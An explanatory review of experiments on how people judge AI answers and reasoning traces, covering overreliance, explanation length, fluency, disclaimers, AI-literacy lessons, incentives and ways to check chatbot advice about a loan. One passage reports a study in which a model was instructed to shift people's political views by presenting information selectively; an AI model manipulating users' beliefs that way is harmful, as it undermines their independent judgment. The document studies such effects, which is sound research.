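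The group shown the summary and the group shown only the answer are much easier to compare, because both used GPT-5 and neither had to press a button. People shown the summary trusted the AI more on average (3.83 out of 5, versus 3.61), but they scored no higher and were no better at telling which of their answers were right.

Even here, people who had seen reasoning answered extra questions after each problem. They rated how useful the reasoning was, whether it matched the AI's answer and how confident they were in that answer. Doing this ten times may have influenced how they rated the AI at the end. It may also help explain why sessions averaged 59 minutes with the summary and 43 with the answer only. Sessions with the full trace included the same extra questions and far more text than those with the summary, but averaged 51 minutes.

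In a shorter workshop paper on the same experiment, Fernandes, Kosch and colleagues (2026) suggest three ways a full trace might do harm. It might use up the attention people need to evaluate it, its fluency might make them feel they have understood, or its argument might settle them on the AI's conclusion before they have considered others. Participants' average ratings of their own workload were between 44 and 46 out of 100 in all three groups, which fits poorly with the first explanation. The experiment didn't test the other two separately.

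### Why a pleasant chat went with overestimation

Fernandes and colleagues tried to explain the overestimation with a mediation analysis, a statistical method for testing whether a cause could affect an outcome through an intermediate factor. They tested whether seeing the AI's reasoning could affect how much people overestimated their scores by changing how much they trusted the AI or enjoyed the interaction.

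The calculation has two steps, both measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's ratings or scores vary.

1. Seeing a trace or a summary raised ratings of enjoyment by 0.45 standard deviations.
2. Among people who saw the same kind of output and trusted the AI equally, those who rated enjoyment one standard deviation higher overestimated their scores by about 0.15 standard deviations more.

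Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.07 standard deviations, or roughly a seventh of a question. The same calculation for trust gives a smaller result that could have been due to chance. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that enjoyment, not trust, links seeing the reasoning to overestimation.

Random assignment supports only the first step, because the researchers randomized who saw reasoning but not who enjoyed the chat. Enjoying the chat may have made people think they had done well. But thinking they had done well may have made people remember the chat more fondly, and people who are enthusiastic about AI may have rated both the chat and their own performance highly. All three explanations could produce the same figures.

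Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected similar ratings of AI translations in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* and describe the paths between them as associations, not causal effects. A mediation analysis can still count against an explanation. This explanation would have been much weaker if reasoning had not made the chat more enjoyable, or if enjoyment had been unrelated to overestimation. To confirm it, researchers would have to vary enjoyment themselves, for example by giving people the same reasoning in dull and lively versions.

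The evidence against trust as an explanation is also weaker than it appears. Trust and enjoyment were strongly correlated (0.65), which made their effects hard to separate. When the researchers left enjoyment out of the analysis, the indirect path through trust was significant too.

Even if this causal explanation is right, it accounts for little of the harm from the full trace. People who saw the full trace overestimated their scores by 0.70 questions more than people who saw only the answer. Enjoyment accounts for about 0.14 of that difference, and about 0.5 remains after allowing for both enjoyment and trust. The researchers report that the summary's effect was "fully mediated", but the total effect was only 0.22 questions and was not statistically significant, so there may have been no effect to explain.

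Fernandes and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of processing fluency, the ease of reading that people mistake for truth or understanding. But the enjoyment ratings came from four items in the UEQ, a standard user experience questionnaire. People rated the chat on scales from boring to exciting, not interesting to interesting, conventional to inventive, and usual to leading edge. None of these scales measures ease of reading, so a trace that was fascinating but hard to follow could score well on all four.

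The questionnaire has separate items for how easy and clear something is, which are closer to fluency. The score that includes them was slightly higher with the full trace (1.07) than with the answer alone (0.89), on a scale from −3 to 3, but the summary made no significant difference. The researchers left this score out of the mediation analysis, so the analysis is only weak evidence that ease of reading was responsible.

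### Longer explanations and confidence in the AI

An explanation's length is easier to vary on its own. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had three older models explain their answers to exam questions and trivia. In the main test of length, 179 people each saw 40 questions and estimated the chance that the AI's answer was right.

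In one question, the task is to say what two carts have in common after one hits the other and sticks to it. The answer is their velocity. Some participants saw only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", while others also saw a short or long explanation. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Each length had versions worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure.

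People were more confident in the AI's answer after a long explanation than after a short one, and more confident after a short one than after the bare statement. The comparison of long and short explanations had a Bayes factor of 25, meaning that the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it did not. (This measures the strength of the evidence and not the size of the effect.)

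The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people were using length as a shortcut. People may instead have given the AI credit for offering reasons, which would be sensible if the reasons were good. But the extra confidence was unwarranted here, because the reasons didn't help people identify the right answers.

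This may not conflict with Fernandes and colleagues' finding that people's confidence hardly changed with the amount of reasoning. Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely the AI was to be right, while Fernandes and colleagues asked people about their own answers. Reading more of an AI's reasoning could make people trust the AI more without changing their confidence in their own answers.

The explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment were also post-hoc and much shorter than a typical reasoning trace. Users may react differently to 12,000 tokens of false starts than to a tidy 115-word explanation.

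People responded even more consistently to stated certainty, with Bayes factors above 100 for every model. This can be useful if the wording is accurate. When the researchers selected only the cases in which the stated certainty matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer, the AUROC of people's estimates was between 0.65 and 0.69, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for ordinary explanations. The higher figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-offs for "sure" and "not sure" using the same data. For one model, the AUROC was 0.69 with the chosen cut-offs but averaged 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried.

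Better estimates did not lead to better answers. On the exam questions, people chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. People who learn that an answer is doubtful still need to know enough to find a better one.

### A confident sentence and a mistake about Miami

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) varied both the quality of an AI's reasoning and its stated certainty. The 68 participants each saw six answers to factual questions, three with correct reasoning and three with flawed reasoning. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither.

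One question asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The AI correctly answered no, but in the flawed version its reasoning first placed Miami in California, then noted that the city is on the Atlantic and concluded that it is not on the West Coast.

| Version | Answer accepted | Trust in the information (1–5) | Confidence in own decision (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 94% | 4.09 | 5.77 |
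| Flawed reasoning | 86% | 3.81 | 5.47 |
| AI expressed certainty | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| No such statement | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| AI expressed doubt | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |

People did respond to flawed reasoning, but whether they read a sentence expressing certainty or one expressing doubt affected all three measures at least as much. The experiment had too few participants to establish which matters more. The certainty statements were unrelated to the quality of the reasoning, so relying on them couldn't help people judge it. In Park and colleagues' larger experiment, readers also flagged fewer real flaws when the wording was confident.

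The answer about Miami was correct despite the mistake in its reasoning, so accepting it was the right decision. Someone who already knew where Miami is could notice the mistake and still accept the answer. If the other answers were also correct, the 86% acceptance rate for flawed reasoning does not measure overreliance.

Sun and colleagues also write that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning did. Their experiment can't support that claim because every group had access to the reasoning. One group had to press a button to see it, but how the reasoning appeared made no significant difference.

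### The feeling of having understood

Ease of reading may once have been a better guide to quality than it is now. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that readers could treat fluent writing as a sign of effort when it was hard to produce, but AI has made it almost effortless. It calls the result a "fluency trap", in which people continue to trust clear text as if someone had put effort into it.

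Several experiments fit this account. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) had 85 participants each use either a standard AI assistant or one of three versions designed to make them think harder. Those who used the standard assistant felt they understood the material well, but they learned the least. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), AI-written explanations of technical charts raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, but these ratings don't measure whether people understood the charts any better.

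*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) comes closest to measuring fluency itself. People who edited scientific abstracts were more confident in their edits when an AI had written the original, and most of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how readable the editors found the text. When editors did not know who had written the original, reviewers were no more likely to accept the edited abstract if an AI had written it first. This mediation analysis has the same weakness as the others, because confident editors may have rated the text as more readable when the editing had gone well.

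People don't always prefer the more readable text. Mao and colleagues showed 306 people AI translations beside the original text. Some translations were easy to read, and others were more faithful to the original. For simple stories, people rated the faithful versions higher. For difficult literary and philosophical prose, the ratings did not reliably differ. People may be able to look past ease of reading when they can see what a text has left out, but this becomes harder with more difficult material.

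In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations had no effect on people's confidence in decisions they made with AI advice. Average confidence was between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, whether people saw one of two kinds of explanation or none. People were slightly more confident when the AI was more certain.

None of these experiments compared smooth and halting versions of the same AI reasoning, so they can't establish how much smoothness alone contributes. They do suggest that readers may miss smoothness as a warning sign, because text that reads easily can make them feel they have understood it, which leaves them little reason to go back and check whether it was too smooth.

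People who believe they think carefully may not be any better at judging their own performance. Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how much they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking when working with AI. Those who gave themselves higher ratings overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of 0.18. This could be because some people rate themselves highly on everything.

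## Attempts to make people check more carefully

People who rate themselves as careful thinkers seem no better at judging how well they have used an AI, so researchers have tried to get users to check answers more carefully, using warnings, redesigned answers, lessons and money. These measures often make people accept fewer wrong answers. But people who have only become more suspicious will also accept fewer right answers, so a trial has to measure both.

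### More suspicious or better at judging

The made-up figures below show why both matter. A reader decides whether to accept each of 100 AI answers. A good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| Reader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions if half the answers are wrong | Good decisions if one in five is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 80% | 60% | 60 | 72 |
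| More suspicious | 60% | 40% | 60 | 60 |
| Better at judging | 80% | 40% | 70 | 76 |

Overreliance falls from 60% to 40% for both changed readers. The suspicious reader makes no more good decisions than before when half the answers are wrong, and 12 fewer when one in five is wrong. That reader has not improved at what researchers call "appropriate reliance", which means following good advice and ignoring bad advice.

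Suspicion alone could still be worthwhile for someone checking a medicine dose, who might be willing to reject several right answers to avoid one wrong one.

### A disclaimer, coloured words and an unstated answer

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) ran a randomised experiment comparing three ways to change AI advice. Each of 400 people in the United States answered two difficult LSAT logic questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers mixed good and bad advice and paid a small bonus for accuracy.

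One group saw the plain advice. Another saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw it with pink and red highlighting on words the model had assigned a low probability. The last group saw advice that hinted at an answer, which they had to work out themselves.

The table gives the results for the logic questions. It covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

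| Version | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |

People who saw the highlighting or the unstated answer followed significantly less of the wrong advice, but they also seemed to follow less of the right advice. Bo and colleagues conclude that the interventions reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

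The disclaimer on the logic questions was the exception. It raised appropriate reliance, measured as the rate of adopting right advice divided by the rate of adopting wrong advice, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). Suspicion alone can raise this ratio. In the made-up table, the suspicious reader's ratio rises from 1.33 to 1.5 while the gap between the two rates stays at 20 points. But people who saw the disclaimer adopted more right advice as well as less wrong advice, which suspicion doesn't explain.

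Chance might explain this result, though, because it was the only significant one among twelve comparisons of the ratio, and the disclaimer had no such effect on the jar estimates. The p-values also appear to come from one-sided tests, which count chance differences in only one direction, since the paper gives p = 0.5 where two versions had the same result. A two-sided test would probably have given a p-value of about 0.08.

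The disappointing results for the other two versions are just as uncertain. Their gaps were wider than the gap for plain advice, but with about 170 judgments per version, I roughly calculate the margin of error on such a comparison to be around 20 points. The experiment was too small to show whether people's judgment improved on the logic questions.

The jar task is a clearer case of suspicion. When the advice left out the final calculation, the share of people's estimates that moved at all towards it fell by a similar amount for good advice (from 91% to 67%) and bad advice (from 85% to 57%). Many people may have ignored the advice because they didn't want to do the sum. Relative to the time they had taken over their first answer, people who saw this version also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those who saw the plain version.

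Participants also judged their own decisions poorly. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or ignored the advice than when they had made the right choice.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

Developers can also change what comes with an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from an invented AI, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. The answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither, and each person saw every combination.

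| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.

Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by almost 5. The second increase could be due to chance, but the explanations clearly didn't help people reject wrong answers. Links raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, so they did more than make people suspicious. Adding an explanation to the links cancelled most of the reduction in acceptance of wrong answers.

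Three of the twelve explanations that supported a wrong answer contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

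This fits Park and colleagues' finding that readers notice contradictions much more often than missing steps. But the contradictions arose naturally in only three questions, so those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people less likely to accept right answers. Most people accepted the wrong answer even when the explanation refuted it.

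### Short lessons about AI

No published trial seems to have taught people to look for overly smooth reasoning, mismatched length or skipped steps and then tested whether they judged AI reasoning better. The closest trials taught people more generally how AI works and where it fails.

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One covered how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, and took about four minutes to read. The other briefly introduced ChatGPT. The students then solved eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, half of which was wrong.

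| Text | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Brief introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% |
| Full lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% |

Participants accepted less wrong advice and less right advice, but only the drop in right advice was significant. The share of good decisions fell from about 63% to 57%. The trial was too small to establish how such lessons affect people in general, but its results match the pattern in the made-up table, where a reader becomes more suspicious without judging better.

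A longer lesson did better on some measures. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop with French pupils aged 13 to 15. It came closest to the advice about smoothness, because it explained why pupils shouldn't accept fluent answers uncritically. Pupils also practised evaluating answers and revising their requests.

Two days after a workshop, 116 pupils, including a group who had not attended it, solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed. After using an incomplete prompt, pupils who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also scored slightly higher, 11.4 points out of 20 against 10.3.

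It is less clear whether they had become better at spotting a bad prompt. They accepted fewer of the incomplete prompts (51.5% against 66.7%), but they were not significantly better overall at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones. The researchers also assigned whole classes by timetable instead of assigning pupils at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

Another approach is to teach people which topics a model gets wrong, so that they don't need to find the error in the text. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), 20 people predicted whether GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, would fail on various questions. After learning its strengths and weaknesses, 18 of them predicted its failures better. But they saw the same questions both times, and the study had no control group. They also got worse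 on some topics, such as moral scenarios, where their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions that didn't fit. A list of weak topics also needs updating whenever the model changes.

Warnings can work well when people face a specific threat. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a model instructed to change their political views. A brief warning that such models can be instructed to persuade, and may present information selectively, roughly halved the change in people's beliefs. It did not significantly lower their trust in generative AI in general. However, the warning was always justified in this experiment, so the results don't show whether warned people can tell a sound argument from a selective one.

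People's ratings of their own skills are a poor measure of whether a lesson worked. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a model in training rated their AI literacy higher than a comparison group did, but trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups. Lessons that start from users' own experience could also miss bad reasoning. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) found that students mostly reported false citations and invented facts, and suggests that flawed reasoning goes unnoticed because detecting it takes subject knowledge.

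### Paying people to be right

Perhaps people could check AI answers well enough if they had a reason to. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in a series of experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without the AI and 6% when they could consult it.

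In a later experiment, some participants had money at stake on every answer. Among those with access to the AI, the stakes raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 16% and the share of "I don't know" responses from 2% to 8%. People with the same stakes but no AI declined to answer 41% of the time. The stakes made people rely less on the AI, but its advice was nearly always wrong, so any kind of distrust would have improved their accuracy.

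*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides a better test because it randomised whether the AI was right or wrong. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on whether they had answered correctly. This raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Shaw and Nave also found that accurate AI advice increased the gains from the incentives, so people don't seem to have simply started rejecting everything.

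The feedback may have mattered more than the money, because someone who learns at once that the AI has misled them can adjust before the next question. A person asking about a lease may not find out for months. Even with both feedback and money, people rejected less than half of the wrong advice.

### What users do without prompting

Outside experiments, users rarely express doubt about an AI's reasoning. In its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) used its own models to classify 9,830 conversations from one week in January. In 15.8% of them, users questioned reasoning that didn't seem to hold up, and in 8.7% they checked facts. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so the rates across all chats may well be lower.

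Users also expressed less doubt when Claude produced something like a document, a program or an interactive tool.

| Behaviour | With such an output | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned the reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Noticed missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |

People may ask fewer questions about work because it looks finished. They may also check it outside the conversation, for example by running a program they receive, and facts matter less in a page layout than in a legal summary. The index is a company's study of its own users. It doesn't record whether the outputs were wrong or whether questioning them led to a better result, so a low rate of questioning doesn't show that users missed many errors.

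### Five ways to check advice about a loan

Suppose someone has a £5,000 loan at 6% interest, due in a year, and £5,000 in savings that earn 4%. They ask a chatbot whether to repay the loan now. It answers, "Yes. Over the year the loan will cost you £300 and your savings will earn £200, so repaying now leaves you £100 better off."

The arithmetic is correct, but the reply omits the lender's 3% fee for early repayment. The fee comes to £150, so repaying now would leave the borrower £50 worse off. The reply contains no false figure, and its length suits the question.

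The borrower could have worked out an answer before asking, but they might well have done the same subtraction, got the same £100 and been wrongly reassured when the chatbot agreed. Answering first is more useful when the two answers differ, because the difference shows where to look, though not which answer is right. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people with plain advice abandoned their first answer for wrong advice almost as often as for right advice. Everyone in that experiment answered first, so it can't show how much the habit helps. Answering first also more than doubled the time spent on the logic questions, because people spent longer on their own answer than on the advice.

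The borrower can ask for the missing step in one more message, such as "What must be true about my loan for this to follow?" A good reply would include the premise that repaying early is free. No experiment described here tested how well people use this question. The reply will probably also list some harmless premises, since Park and colleagues' AI checker raised many false alarms when they told it to look for missing premises.

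Follow-up questions in general have a weak record. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT, then try again using follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". In 44 of 47 cases, people kept the same final answer. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. ChatGPT's first answer had usually been right, so there were few mistakes to correct, but the follow-ups raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

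The borrower could instead ask again in a fresh conversation, preferably with neutral wording such as "Should I repay this loan now or keep the savings?" If one reply mentions a fee and another doesn't, the borrower has found the gap within a minute or two. If every reply gives £100, the borrower has learned less, because a model can leave out the same thing each time. In Althoubi's experiments, wrong answers often agreed with each other.

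Inconsistent answers within one conversation can also alert users to errors. When one of the 16 participants asked whether Tesla's first car came before or after the founding of Dropbox, ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. Dropbox was founded in 2007, so the change reversed the answer. The participant noticed, asked about the individual facts over three more rounds and reached the correct answer.

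If a borrower asked for the case against repaying, the answer would probably include the fee, and might also include the risk of an emergency with no savings left and the chance that interest rates will rise. A borrower who can't check these objections may only become more hesitant, and Palod and colleagues offer little evidence that showing people both sides helps.

The only way to settle the matter is to check the loan agreement, which takes perhaps five minutes. Checking outside the model also has the best experimental support of the five methods. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, when Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time when they opened a link and 24.2% when they didn't. They also spent about twice as long on a question when they opened links, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. The researchers didn't assign who opened links, so part of the difference in accuracy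 may come from more careful people opening more of them. Most participants, 189 of 308, never opened any.

Even people who opened a link gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Checking outside the model works only if the reader checks the right thing. A borrower who looked up the two interest rates would find that both were correct and might repay the loan with more confidence. If they asked the chatbot what its answer assumes and then looked for that in the agreement, they would find the fee.
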